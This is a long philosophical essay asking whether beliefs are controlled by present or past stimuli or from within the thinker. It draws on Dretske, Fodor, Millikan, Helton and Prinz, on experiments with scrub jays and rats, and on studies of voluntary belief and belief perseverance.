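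Dretske starts from the way smoke carries information about fire, a relation he calls indication. In his strict sense, one thing indicates another only if it guarantees the other under certain background conditions. Smoke from a machine therefore doesn't indicate a fire, and there is no false indication. To explain how beliefs can be false, Dretske adds functions. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, and the same tube could serve as a pressure gauge. Because its function is to indicate temperature, it gives a wrong reading if a change in pressure moves the mercury.

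Dretske also finds such functions in some marine bacteria, which contain magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so swimming north takes a bacterium away from the surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to it. On Dretske's view the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-poor water. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), he denies that the bacteria have full beliefs, because he thinks beliefs require a connected set of representational systems, acquired partly through associative learning and ready to guide the animal's behaviour.

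Suppose the woman grew up on a dairy farm. As a girl, she went into state C when she saw a cow in daylight. If she then fetched the milk pail, she soon had warm milk to drink. After enough such mornings, C alone began to make her fetch the pail. The philosopher Stephen Stich summarizes how Dretske explains this kind of learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Conditioning links C to fetching the pail *because* C indicates a cow. Learning thus gives C the function of indicating cows, so it now represents them. Since C also helps determine what the girl does, it is a belief, or at least what Stich calls a "proto-belief".

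Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* is regularly followed by its effect, and a *structuring cause* is what makes the triggering cause produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. On the farm, C triggers the girl's walk to the pail. The structuring cause is the past connection between C and cows, which explains why C causes her to go to the pail instead of up a tree. Dretske uses the distinction to argue that facts about what a state represents can help explain behaviour, even though biological events trigger the behaviour.

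This is a precise form of historical control. Skinner also held that past stimuli give present stimuli their power, but on Dretske's account the past gives an inner state a function, which makes error possible. When the horse triggers C on the dark night, no cow is present, so C fails to perform its function and the woman's belief is false.

Fodor raised two objections to an earlier version of this account. The first is that there is no clear point at which learning ends and mistakes begin, since children use words both correctly and incorrectly while they are learning them. The second is that if the girl had met a horse in the dark the day before her training ended, it would have triggered C too, so perhaps she learned to detect anything that is either a cow or a horse in the dark. A defender can't reply that her father meant to teach her about cows, because that would explain the content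 of her state by the content of his.

Dretske has a better reply, which appeals to the milk. A horse would not have filled the pail, so C became linked to the pail because of its connection with cows, whatever else might have triggered it. But a cow that had stopped giving milk would not have filled the pail either. The reward seems to give C the function of indicating cows that are giving milk, which is not what the woman means by "cow". The other things she learned to do with cows might give C the right function, but it would be surprising if rewards did this for every concept a child acquires. Slater goes further in *Naturalizing Semantics*, arguing that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible, and that his functions fall short of the kind of aboutness that beliefs have.

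Robert Rupert's *best test theory* (1999) replaces training with a count of what has happened over a person's life. The theory applies only to *natural kinds*, such as animal species and chemical substances. A basic mental symbol refers to the kind whose members cause it at the highest rate, even if another kind causes it more often. Suppose the woman has met 200 cows, of which 190 caused C, and 50 horses, of which 2 caused C on dark nights. The rates are 95 per cent for cows and 4 per cent for horses, so C refers to cows and she is wrong about the animal by the gate.

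The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of causal theories suggests two difficulties for Rupert. First, a city child who has often heard "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may think of pigs more reliably when she hears the question than when she meets a pig, but her thought is not about the question. Second, cows affect the woman only through patterns of light, sound or smell at her sense organs. Whenever a cow causes C, one of these patterns causes it too, so the patterns are at least as efficient as the cows. Rupert can exclude them if they are not natural kinds. Without the restriction to natural kinds, his theory would imply that her thoughts about cows are really about these proximal stimuli.

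### Fodor's dependent laws

Fodor tries to solve the disjunction problem without functions or a history of learning. His idea is that some causes of C depend on others. On his theory, C means "cow" if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that cows cause C.
- Anything else that causes C does so only because cows do, while cows don't cause C because the other things do.
- This dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the connections arose.

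On the dark night, the horse causes C only because the woman mistakes it for a cow. If cows stopped causing C in her, horses in the dark would stop causing it too. But if she always carried a torch, horses would never cause C, and cows still would. So horses' causing C depends on cows' causing it, but not the other way round. C therefore means "cow", and her belief about the horse is false.

The third condition is meant to exclude cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A dog salivates at a bell only because it already salivated at food, but its salivation doesn't mean food. The bell's power to cause salivation depends historically on the food's power to do so, so the case doesn't satisfy the condition.

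Fodor's theory also applies to thoughts about absent things, which were a problem for Skinner. If someone asks the woman what kind of animal is called Bessie, the question may make her think of cows when none are nearby. She thinks of them because the question's connection to C depends on the connection between C and cows. Present stimuli can therefore determine when she has the thought without determining what it is about.

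But cows may not be the cause on which the others depend. Suppose, unrealistically, that every cow put the same pattern of light on the woman's retina, and that cows could cause C only through this pattern. If cows changed their appearance, they would stop causing C, but the old pattern would still cause it. If the pattern stopped causing C, cows would stop causing it too. By Fodor's conditions, C would then mean the pattern. In reality, cows look different from different angles, and they also moo and smell. If one of these signs stopped causing C, the others would still cause it, so there may be no single cause on which all the others depend. In that case, C doesn't meet Fodor's conditions for meaning anything.

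Another problem is that some causes of C may not depend on cows. A carefully placed electrode could presumably produce C in the woman's brain even if cows no longer did.

Fodor's critics also ask why horses in the dark should depend on cows to cause C. C is a physical event in the brain, so we might expect that many things could cause it independently. It would be circular to explain the dependence by saying that the woman takes the horse for a cow and that C means "cow", because the dependence was supposed to explain what C means.

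### Systems that produce representations and systems that use them

Karen Neander's theory is the closest to premise 1. She holds that perceptual systems have the function of responding to things. Roughly, if a visual system has the function of entering a certain state in response to a certain property, that state represents the property. In *A mark of the mental* (2017), she applies this theory only to nonconceptual representations in sensing and perceiving, described in the book's abstract as the "most tractable part" of the problem of how thoughts are about the world.

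Any such theory has to explain why a visual state represents the surface of an object rather than the light from it, since the system responds to both. Peter Schulte has extended Neander's theory to explain this by appealing to perceptual constancies, according to the PhilArchive listing for Lance Balthazar's forthcoming paper on the challenges that colour raises. A constancy is a steady response to an object despite changes in the stimulus. A lump of coal in sunshine can send more light to the eye than white paper in deep shade, but the coal still looks black and the paper white. If vision is supposed to give the same result for the same surface in different light, we can reasonably say that it represents the surface.

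On Neander's theory, by contrast, the woman's visual system may represent a large, dark shape with four legs, and the horse by the gate fits that description. Her perception could therefore be accurate in every respect while her belief is false. Because the theory covers only perception, it doesn't explain her mistake.

Belief would be harder to explain this way than perception. The woman could come to believe that there is a cow by the gate because she sees a shape, hears a moo or reads a note from the farmer. She could also count nine cows in the barn, remember that the farm has ten, and conclude that the last one is by the gate. For perception, we can hope to specify what the system should respond to and what state it should go into. But a belief can draw on anything else she believes, so there may be no one kind of thing that the system is supposed to respond to when it forms this one.

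Knoll's *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science* (2015) gives a reason to doubt that perception is the right model for belief. He argues that many early perceptual processes are computations that scientists can explain without saying what the states involved represent. He thinks content becomes necessary when a process is open to isotropic revision, meaning revision in light of anything the person believes. Knoll doesn't claim that perceptual states lack content. But if he is right, content is most useful for explaining the processes that are least like a response to a stimulus, and a theory that fits early vision may leave out much of what a theory of belief must explain.

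Ruth Millikan's theory uses functions in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that, on such theories, content depends at least partly on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. Millikan focuses on the systems that use it. Roughly, a state represents the condition that must hold for those systems to do their job in the normal way. The magnets in the bacteria respond to the Earth's magnetic field, but following the magnets keeps the bacteria alive only if there is oxygen-poor water in that direction. On Millikan's approach, the magnets therefore represent the oxygen-poor water, even though the water doesn't move them.

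If the woman acts on her belief about the animal by the gate, she may fetch a pail and try to milk it. The systems that use C succeed in their normal way only if there is a cow, so C means "cow" and her belief is false. This would be true even if most of the animals that had ever triggered C were horses. Similarly, a rabbit's alarm state could represent a dog even if it usually occurred when there was none, because freezing at a harmless shape does little harm compared with being caught.

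Critics reply that this kind of theory also leaves it unclear which content a mental state has. Rabbits seem to benefit from detecting dogs, rather than things that merely look like dogs, because only the dogs eat them. By the same reasoning, though, the alarm state may represent predators of a certain sort, of which dogs are only one example. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan objects more broadly that none of the informational or teleological theories on offer picks out content as exact as mental representations are supposed to have. The relations these theories rely on connect a mental state to stages of cows as well as to cows. This is Quine's "gavagai" problem, which remains after the move from present stimuli to functions.

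If Millikan is right, a state's functions can explain what it is about even if the state does not have the function of being controlled by what it represents. Her account would then support a theory of belief based on functions but undermine premise 1.

### Protons, next year and unicorns

The woman has met plenty of cows, so one might try to explain her belief about the animal at the gate by those stimuli. Suitable stimuli are harder to find for beliefs about things that nobody has seen. People can also believe indefinitely many things, including that elephants despise bowling and that 245 + 382 = 627. Fodor argues that this would be hard to explain if each belief were a separate state with its own connection to the world. He concludes that beliefs have parts that we can recombine, like the words in a sentence. A causal theory can then apply to the parts, and the content of a whole belief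 depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together.

A physicist believes that a proton made the curved track on a screen, though she has never seen a proton. Fodor answers that theories and instruments bring thoughts under the control of things we can't observe. The proton affects the detector, which lights up the screen, and her theory leads her to think of a proton when she sees the track. If the particle had been an electron, the track would have curved the other way and she would have thought of an electron. Her belief passes the test for control because it depends on which particle came through.

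Her thought also depends on her theory, since a colleague with a different theory might look at the same track and think of something else. Robert Cummins argued in 1997 that causal theories of content are incompatible with the way theories shape our perception of objects. One step in his argument is that causal theories require a separate mechanism for detecting whatever each basic representation stands for. Fodor can reply that it doesn't matter how the connection works, as long as it is a law that protons cause thoughts of protons. But if a theory provides the connection, the proton's control over her thought depends on other beliefs that already have content.

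Dretske would have to say that the physicist's training gave one of her states the function of indicating protons. That is possible, but her teachers presumably rewarded her for answers that agreed with their own readings of the tracks. It is then hard to explain, without mentioning what her teachers meant, why her state has the function of indicating protons rather than tracks of a certain shape.

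Suppose the woman believes that there will be cows in this field next year. This belief is harder to explain because next year's cows, like tomorrow's meeting, have had no effects yet. Dretske's notion of indication may help, since a sign must make what it indicates certain but need not be its effect. A falling barometer can be a sign of a storm because the same weather system produces both. The farmer's plans might likewise lead to next year's cows and, when he mentions his plans, to the woman's belief. But the plans don't make the cows certain, because he could sell the farm in the spring, so her belief doesn't indicate the cows in Dretske's strict sense.

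A causal theorist can say instead that the parts of the belief got their content from cows, fields and past years. That is plausible for COW and FIELD, but it doesn't explain what makes the belief about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar problem with addition and negation, which are too abstract to cause anything. In response, causal theorists usually claim only that their conditions are *sufficient* for content, and suggest that some symbols get their meaning from their relations to other symbols. If "next year" is one of those symbols, control explains at most part of what the belief is about. Millikan's account has less trouble, because if the woman buys hay because of her belief, the hay is useful only if the cows are there. However, she might have other plans for the field, and what she does with the belief would then depend on those plans.

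Unicorns have never caused anyone to think of them. Fodor can appeal to a law that unicorns would cause "unicorn" thoughts if there were any, since laws connect properties and may hold even when nothing has those properties. This reply works for kinds of thing but not for individuals, such as the planet Vulcan, which some astronomers once believed in. Alternatively, the thought of a unicorn may consist of thoughts of a horse, a horn and the relation between them. Horses and horned animals could then have controlled how a person learned the parts, even though no unicorn controlled the whole thought.

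This last answer is reasonable, but it limits the argument. At best, learning might bring concepts such as HORSE and HORN under the control of the things they represent. Even then, it would not follow that a belief made from those concepts is, or is supposed to be, controlled by what the belief represents. The belief that there will be cows next year can work well even though nothing next year has controlled it. The gap in premise 2 therefore remains for a large class of beliefs.

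### Whether people can believe at will

Descartes thought it obvious that we can often give or withhold assent at will. Hobbes replied that belief has nothing to do with the will, and many recent philosophers agree. *Choosing and Refusing*, which reports seven experiments on how ordinary people think about belief, distinguishes two arguments for Hobbes's view.

Bernard Williams (1973) gave one argument that the nature of belief makes believing at will impossible. Beliefs are supposed to be true. If someone could acquire a belief at will, he could acquire it whether or not it was true, and he would know this. It is then hard to see how he could regard the resulting state as a belief about how things are.

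William Alston's (1988) other argument is that humans lack the power to believe at will, even if some other creature could have it. He compared believing with digesting. The concept of digestion doesn't rule out a creature that digests its food when it chooses, but we have no such control over our gastric juices. Alston reported that he couldn't believe at will that the United States was still a colony of Great Britain, and thought even an offer of $500 million wouldn't change this. He said the same about all normal beliefs based on perception, introspection or memory.

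The experiments in *Choosing and Refusing* offer a reply. In one of them, 350 Americans read a story about Mrs Platters, a governor's chief of staff. The governor says that anyone who stays in his administration must be in a certain mental state about a bill, and she chooses to comply. Different versions of the story covered ten mental states, including believing, knowing, wanting and intending. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read about belief gave an average of 5.58 to the statement that she *can choose to* believe that the bill will pass, the highest average for any of the states. In a second version of the experiment, with 334 people and a story about extraterrestrials, the average for belief was 6.0.

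The researchers conclude that voluntary belief is conceptually possible, and probably psychologically possible too, because people who misunderstood belief so badly could hardly understand one another so well. This counts against Williams, since most people seem to think what he calls unthinkable. But the participants were less sure that the choice had worked. Their agreement that Mrs Platters now believed the bill would pass *because* she had chosen to was not reliably above the midpoint in the first experiment, and it averaged 4.97 in the second. They were also quite willing to say that she could choose to *know* something. The researchers suggest that participants thought she only had to add the belief, but participants may also have taken "choose to believe" to mean something like "decide to go along with it".

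Another experiment in the series found that people regard belief as more voluntary when it rests on inference than when it rests on perception. Even if they are wrong about how voluntary belief is, this suggests that most people don't think believing and perceiving are equally constrained.

The third premise is probably true of the woman in the field, who can't decide to believe that the animal by the gate is a giraffe. But it doesn't follow that stimuli control her belief. She can't change her cell metabolism at will either, and no series of sights and sounds determines it. The conclusion follows only if nothing besides the will and stimuli could control belief. Even Hobbes didn't assume this, because he said that we believe "whatever is proved by valid arguments or is related in a credible manner", and a valid argument is not a pattern of energy at a sense organ.

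The premise is also compatible with organismic control. Someone lying in the dark may be able to recall her belief about tomorrow's meeting whenever she likes, and use it to decide when to set her alarm, even though she can't choose to believe that the meeting is at four. So philosophers can say that a thinker controls her thoughts from within without saying that she can believe whatever she wants.

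Suppose that, still in the dark, she adds 245 and 382 in her head and gets 627. She can't make herself believe the answer is 628, even if she would prefer it. Switching on a lamp or playing music doesn't change her answer. But if we could change one of her other beliefs, so that she remembered the first number as 254, her answer would become 636. Past stimuli gave her the two numbers, and a teacher once showed her how to add, but she now seems unable to resist the answer because of how it relates to other things she believes. Whether that relation is a kind of stimulus control or an alternative to it depends on whether having evidence for a belief is the same as receiving a stimulus.

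## The view that thought is controlled from within

A woman who adds 245 and 382 in the dark learned her numbers from other people, but no light or sound prompts her to start adding, and nothing outside her supplies the answer. Some philosophers think this independence makes her state a thought. They accept that stimuli often cause thoughts, but claim that a thinker can also call up a representation, keep it in mind and use it without a stimulus prompting her.

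The case for this view begins with the usefulness of thinking about things that aren't present. An animal that could represent only what it was currently sensing could run from a fox in front of it, but it couldn't consider whether the fox would come back tonight. Nes and colleagues observe that we can think about the remote past, the distant future and fiction. We receive no stimuli from these now, so we must be able to think about them without such stimuli. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug-and-play devices*, points out that most research on concepts concerns how people categorize things, because experimenters need a stimulus for participants to respond to. He thinks it is just as important that people can use concepts to work out what to do "unprompted by a current incoming stimulus".

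In his book on emotions, Jesse Prinz defines cognitions as states containing representations that are under direct organismic control, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Gut Reactions*. He contrasts this with control by the environment, as when a snake brings on a hiker's fear. Metapsychology's *Gut Reactions* quotes his remark that we do not choose to be afraid and often try not to be. People can frighten themselves by recalling something scary, but Prinz denies that this makes ordinary fear an act of cognition.

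Many thoughts also arise unsummoned. Church bells, for example, make one man think of his grandmother. Prinz deals with this by distinguishing having a thought from the act of thinking. The bells cause the man's thought, but it still counts as a thought, presumably because it contains a representation he could also have called up himself. On this reading, organismic control is an ability that a thinker need not use every time. The radio announcer is therefore not a counterexample, because although present light controls her reports about Silva, she can also think about Silva at home with the curtains drawn.

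The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews comments that Prinz's definition sounds much like the view that cognitions are products of the will, and that both notions are mysterious. The similarity doesn't commit Prinz to the view that people can believe things at will, since a person can use a representation without accepting it. But for the same reason, organismic control explains thinking better than it explains believing. Something else must determine which thoughts a person accepts out of those she can call up.

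Organismic control does not exclude historical control either. Beebe's *Furnishing the Mind* is a review of Prinz's earlier book, *Furnishing the Mind: Concepts and Their Perceptual Basis*. If concepts have a perceptual basis, past stimuli may have given a thinker her concepts even though she now decides when to use them.

### Putting concepts together

Gareth Evans described another kind of freedom in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He argued that someone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G she has a conception of. For example, a person who can think that the street is wet and that the soup is cold can also think that the street is cold. Philosophers call this requirement the *generality constraint*. Evans added that the property must be of a suitable kind for the thing, so the constraint presumably doesn't require anyone to be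 able to think that the soup is married.

Vision also seems to meet something like this constraint, so the constraint doesn't separate thinking from seeing. For example, Nes and colleagues say that someone who can see a red square next to a green triangle can surely also see a green square next to a red triangle. Philosophers have looked for exceptions. Kent Johnson says he can see a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but doubts he can see a large glass sphere inside a small black box. Since a large sphere can't fit inside a small box, the limit may come from which scenes are possible rather than from how vision represents them.

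Honeybees are another example. A bee returning to the hive performs a dance that indicates the direction and distance of food, and the dance can combine many directions with many distances. But the combination she uses depends on the flight she has just made. She doesn't seem able to try out a combination to see what would follow from it.

In *Putting Thoughts to Work*, Elisabeth Camp (2009) argues that concepts are representational abilities that a thinker can recombine systematically, actively and independently of stimuli. On her account, this independence makes the recombining a form of reasoning. She describes creatures that lack it as "passive reactors, at the mercy of their environments" (quoted in Quilty-Dunn 2020, *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*). A driver can see a traffic signal with the green lamp at the top only if light from one reaches her, but she can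 think of such a signal at any time and consider whether it would confuse people.

Tyler Burge reaches a similar position from the structure of thought. He holds that a perception has the structure of a phrase such as "that red square", in which every element helps to pick out something present. In the thought "that table is brown", TABLE helps to pick out the table, but BROWN attributes something to a table that the thinker has already picked out. Burge calls this *pure predication*, and on his view a representation is a concept only if it can work in this way. A thinker can also use BROWN to think that the table is not brown, or that some tables are brown, and Burge argues that the elements of a perception cannot be used in these ways.

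Burge's condition isn't directly about stimuli, since someone might think "that table is brown" only while looking at the table. But a concept with this freedom can take part in inferences, and inferences can lead to conclusions about things from which the thinker receives no stimuli. Philosophers illustrate this with a legendary dog that belonged to the Stoic Chrysippus. The dog chases an animal to a fork in the road, sniffs one branch, finds no scent and runs down the other without sniffing it. If the dog reasons that the animal went one way or the other and didn't go this way, it reaches a conclusion about a road it hasn't sniffed. But we can't tell from one chase whether the dog reasoned, because historical control could produce the same behaviour. Earlier chases may have taught the dog to try the other road whenever the one it sniffed had no scent.

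Jake Quilty-Dunn objects that Camp and Burge confuse what a concept is with what its owner can do with it. He considers an animal that applies a concept when it sees a certain kind of thing, but has too little working memory to keep the concept active once the thing is out of sight. If a chip in its brain gave it more memory, it could use the concept in reasoning. Quilty-Dunn argues that the animal had the concept all along and lacked only the memory. He adds that defenders of independence already make exceptions for people who can't recombine their concepts because of injury or trauma. If damage doesn't remove a concept, it is hard to see why a naturally small memory should.

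This is a good argument that an animal can *have* a concept without being able to use it independently. It is a weaker argument against the claim about thinking. Until the animal gets the chip, it never thinks about anything absent, and we might say that it has concepts but doesn't yet think with them. But then independence no longer explains content. If the animal's concept already represents hawks, something other than organismic control makes it a concept of hawks. Those who want to explain thought from within therefore need a theory of content as much as their opponents do.

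### What jays and rats take from the past

Experiments on animals can show whether something absent guides behaviour, because the experimenters know what each animal has encountered. In *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays* (1998), Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let jays hide food in trays of sand. Jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but only the worms rot. Each bird hid one food in one place and, 120 hours later, the other food in another place. It could search both places 4 hours after that, when the worms had been in the sand for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food it had hidden first.

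In earlier trials, some of the birds had found that worms were rotten after 124 hours. For other birds, the experimenters had always replaced old worms with fresh ones. Before the tests, the experimenters removed all the food so that the birds could not see or smell it. The birds that had found rotten worms searched mainly for worms after 4 hours and mainly for peanuts after 124. The birds that had always found fresh worms preferred to search for worms after both intervals.

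Present stimuli can't explain this pattern, since there was nothing in the sand to detect. Historical control explains it well. When the experimenters varied what the birds had hidden, where they had hidden it and what they had found on earlier occasions, the birds' choices varied too. Only the time since the bird hid the food is hard to explain this way, because the passing of 124 hours is not a stimulus. The bird has to keep track of it somehow, perhaps by how much its memory has faded.

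In a later experiment, the match between stimuli and choices is less direct. Clayton, Kara Yu and Dickinson (2003) let jays hide crickets, then gave them new information about how fast crickets rot. The birds changed where they searched. They had learned where the crickets were and how fast they rot from separate past stimuli, but their choice came from combining the two, and neither stimulus alone matches it. Neither this study nor the earlier one shows that a jay can recall its stores unprompted, because in both the experimenters put the trays in front of the birds.

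Evidence from the brain comes closer to showing a series of representations without matching stimuli. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when an animal is in a particular place. While a rat runs about, its place cells follow its position much as perceptions follow stimuli. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from these cells in four rats as they looked for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 identical wells in its floor. Each day one well served as "home". Chocolate appeared there every second time, and in between it appeared in a well the rat could not predict.

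When a rat paused, its place cells sometimes fired in a rapid burst whose order traced a path across the arena. Before the rat set off for home, the path tended to run from its current position to the home well. It also predicted the route the rat then took, even if the rat had not made that trip before.

Historical control again explains part of the result, because the rat had learned that day where home was. If the experimenters had chosen a different well, the paths would presumably have led there instead. But a burst lasts only a fraction of a second, and the light on the rat's retina hardly changes while its cells represent one place after another. So a succession of stimuli can't be putting the places in order. In Stegmann's terms, the same cells fire in an externally ordered series when the rat runs and in something much closer to an internally ordered one when it stops.

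It is less certain that the bursts are plans. Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, studied rats in a maze with several arms. The bursts tended to represent places where the rats had found food before or hadn't been lately, and did not predict which arm the rats would choose next. Either way, the series is internally ordered. But a series can run by itself without the animal controlling when it starts, so this isn't yet organismic control.

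### One wet street, two beliefs

Suppose a woman and a man look out of the same window, one after the other, and see that the street is wet. Nothing outside changes in between. The woman knows that a street-cleaning lorry that sprays water has just passed, and she believes that it made the street wet. The man doesn't know about the lorry, and he believes that it rained.

The light that reaches the man's and the woman's eyes is as similar as it could be, and the street presumably looks the same to both of them, yet they reach different beliefs. Someone who wants to explain belief by stimuli can easily reply that the woman heard the lorry at half past six, while the man was asleep. This is a good use of historical control. If the sound had woken the man too, he would probably have shared her belief.

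But to understand why the sound mattered, we need to distinguish a stimulus from evidence. A stimulus is an event at a sense organ, and we can describe it without saying what the person believes. Evidence is whatever supports one belief over another, and that support depends on what else the person has reason to believe.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose both neighbours went to bed thinking that there was a 20 per cent chance of rain, and that rain would certainly leave the street wet. The man thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the street would be wet if it hadn't rained. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of rain given a wet street is then

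0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83.

The woman knows that the lorry would have made the street wet anyway, so for her the figure is

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2.

The same pattern of light from the wet street is strong evidence of rain for the man, raising the probability he assigns to rain from 20 to 83 per cent, but it leaves the woman's probability unchanged.

Stimuli can also change beliefs without serving as evidence. *Two Worlds, One Mind* (Helton 2015) describes a person who believes that there are no extra-terrestrials, then reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one. In one version, she gives up her belief because of the report. In another, the shock makes her fall off her chair, and the blow to her head happens to erase the belief. The same report leads to the loss of the same belief in both versions, but she responds to evidence only in the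 first.

A stimulus may also come from the object a belief is about and still give the believer no reason to change her mind. Grace Helton counts evidence against a belief as available only if the person thinks of the facts in the same way as in the belief. Suppose someone who believes that Clark Kent can't fly watches Superman fly past. She sees the man her belief is about doing what she believes he can't do. But she doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, so it isn't irrational for her to keep her belief.

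Helton notes that philosophers disagree about what evidence is. Some say it consists of mental states that the person has conscious access to, and others say it consists at least partly of states of affairs, such as the street's being wet. On either view, evidence is not the energy that reaches a sense organ.

W. V. Quine would have resisted this separation. In "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969) he wrote that the stimulation of our sensory receptors is ultimately all the evidence anyone has had. That is plausible if it means we would know nothing about the world without such stimulation. But it doesn't imply that each belief is supposed to follow some stimulation, because the neighbours would be mistaken to treat the same light in the same way.

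One objection is that background knowledge also affects perception. Helton and Nanay (2023), in *Against the Very Idea of a Perceptual Belief*, give the example of an American television programme that bleeped out harmless words in politicians' speeches. Viewers heard the missing words as expletives because they knew what people usually bleep out. So a state that background knowledge helps to determine isn't necessarily a belief. Belief seems to differ from perception in how it relates to new evidence.

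### Beliefs that evidence can change

If the man looks up and sees that the roofs are dry, he ought to give up his belief that it rained, and he can. According to Helton, this ability is essential to belief. On her *revisability view*, a mental state is a belief only if the person's psychology allows her to revise it rationally in response to any available and sufficiently strong evidence that conflicts with it. The evidence may support something incompatible with the belief, as the dry roofs do, or it may undermine the belief's grounds. If someone believes that there is a bison in the distance because she seems to see one, evidence that her eyesight is failing conflicts with her belief even though it isn't evidence that no bison is there.

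Helton argues that people are able to revise any of their beliefs when they have strong enough evidence against it. The first premise is that rationality requires them to revise the belief in that case. The second is that if rationality requires people to revise a state, they are able to revise it.

The second premise is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", which not everyone accepts. A man who has gambled away a loan arguably still ought to repay it, although he can't. Helton's premise is more plausible than the general principle, because it concerns what kind of state is open to rational criticism. If two lines still look unequal to someone after she has measured them and found that they are equal, we don't call her irrational, which is a reason to think that the demand to revise applies only to states that evidence can change. But a critic could say that some prejudices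 are irrational precisely because no evidence can change them.

The comparison with perception is clearest in illusions such as the Müller-Lyer lines. Helton's other example is a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which simple shapes move around. Viewers see the shapes as acting on intentions, although they know that shapes have none. Helton claims only that *some* perceptual states can't be revised, so beliefs could still occasionally change how things look. Her test also doesn't cover all thought, since an idle daydream is a thought and evidence has no bearing on it.

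Psychologists have often found that people keep believing something after the evidence for it has been discredited. In a classic experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) asked students to read 25 pairs of suicide notes and say which note in each pair was real. They told some students they had got 24 right, some 17 and others 10. The researchers then explained that they had fixed these scores in advance, regardless of how the students had done. The students who had received high scores still rated their performance and ability more highly than those who had received low scores. Other researchers have since found the same effect, called *belief perseverance*, with different tasks.

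Helton allows for cases like this, because her view requires only that people *can* revise their beliefs, and she accepts that they often fail to. The same experimenters provided some evidence that the students could. In a second study, they also told some participants about perseverance and how it might affect them. This generally removed the participants' false beliefs about themselves, whereas no explanation makes the Müller-Lyer lines look equal.

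Belief perseverance is excellent evidence that past stimuli control some beliefs, but it also suggests that the function of beliefs is to follow evidence. The experimenters assigned the scores at random, so the difference between the groups must come from the scores they heard. The students' self-assessments still depended on those scores after the scores had stopped being evidence, which is why we think something has gone wrong. If the function of a belief were to follow past stimuli, these self-assessments would be working perfectly. Perception is different, because seeing the two lines as unequal may be what a healthy visual system does with that pattern of light.

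One explanation of the effect supports the idea that beliefs sustain one another. A student who hears that she got 24 right may conclude that she is good at understanding people, and recall occasions when she was. When she is later told that the score was false, she still has these thoughts, and they support her belief without it. If this explanation is right, the false score starts a series of beliefs, each depending partly on the ones before it.

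### When the explanation becomes trivial

Those who want to explain belief by stimuli can reply that, in the example of the wet street, the woman's background beliefs came from stimuli too. She knew about the lorry because she heard it, and she recognized the sound because she had once seen and heard the lorry at the same time. They can say that if we trace her beliefs back far enough, we find only stimuli.

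Tracing a belief's history back doesn't quite lead to stimuli alone, because at every stage a stimulus produces a belief only together with what the person already believes or is disposed to learn. Even at the start of that history, an infant treats some things as similar and others as different before anyone has taught her anything. Defenders of stimulus control can accept this, because a stimulus can control a belief without being its only cause. But the neighbours' background beliefs determine which conclusion each of them draws from the same light, whereas the comb of a music box leaves the order of the tones to the pegs.

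The defender may then include every stimulus that a person has ever received. Beliefs surely depend on this total in some way, since it is hard to find two people with the same beliefs about everything and wholly different histories. But the total cannot explain a particular belief, because it does not distinguish one belief from another. The same explanation would have to cover why the woman believes in the lorry rather than the rain, why she thinks that 245 and 382 make 627, and why she has never believed in ghosts. Chomsky made a related complaint about behaviourists who found a suitable stimulus only after they had heard the remark.

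Even the total of a person's past and present stimuli may not be enough to explain a belief. Suppose twins have received exactly the same stimuli all their lives. Lying in the dark, one of them adds the two numbers, and the other can't be bothered. Only the first now believes that the sum is 627. Some difference between their brains must account for this, since their stimuli were the same.

To avoid making a trivial claim, a defender of historical control has to name particular stimuli and say what the person would have believed without them. This is often possible. For example, the sound of the lorry explains the difference between the neighbours, if we take for granted that the woman knows what the sound means. This explanation is informative and could turn out to be false.

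Beliefs that result from long reasoning are harder to explain by stimulus control. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier concluded that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 he calculated where the planet must be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place. The observations of Uranus controlled part of what Le Verrier believed, since different positions would have led him to point to a different part of the sky. But George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, knew about the same discrepancies and suspected that the law of gravity might not hold exactly at such distances. The observations explain why both men thought something was wrong, but not why one believed in a planet and the other doubted the law. To explain that difference, we have to look at what else each man believed and how he reasoned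 from it.

The defender can also reply that independence comes in degrees, so there is no point at which stimulus control stops and thought begins. Helton and Bence Nanay argue that there is no clear line between perceptual beliefs and other beliefs, and suggest treating beliefs as more or less perceptual. The neighbours' belief that the street is wet is close to what they see. The woman's belief that the lorry wetted it is further from what she sees, and if she then concludes that the council has changed its timetable, that belief is further still. Stegmann's notion of control also allows for degrees.

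This reply succeeds against anyone who says that a thought must be entirely free of stimuli. It is weaker against Prinz and Camp, who require only that the thinker be able to use her concepts without a prompt. The woman can recall all three of her beliefs in bed tonight, including the belief that the street was wet. And if beliefs lie on a spectrum, stimuli explain less towards one end and the person's other beliefs explain more, so a single theory would have to cover both.

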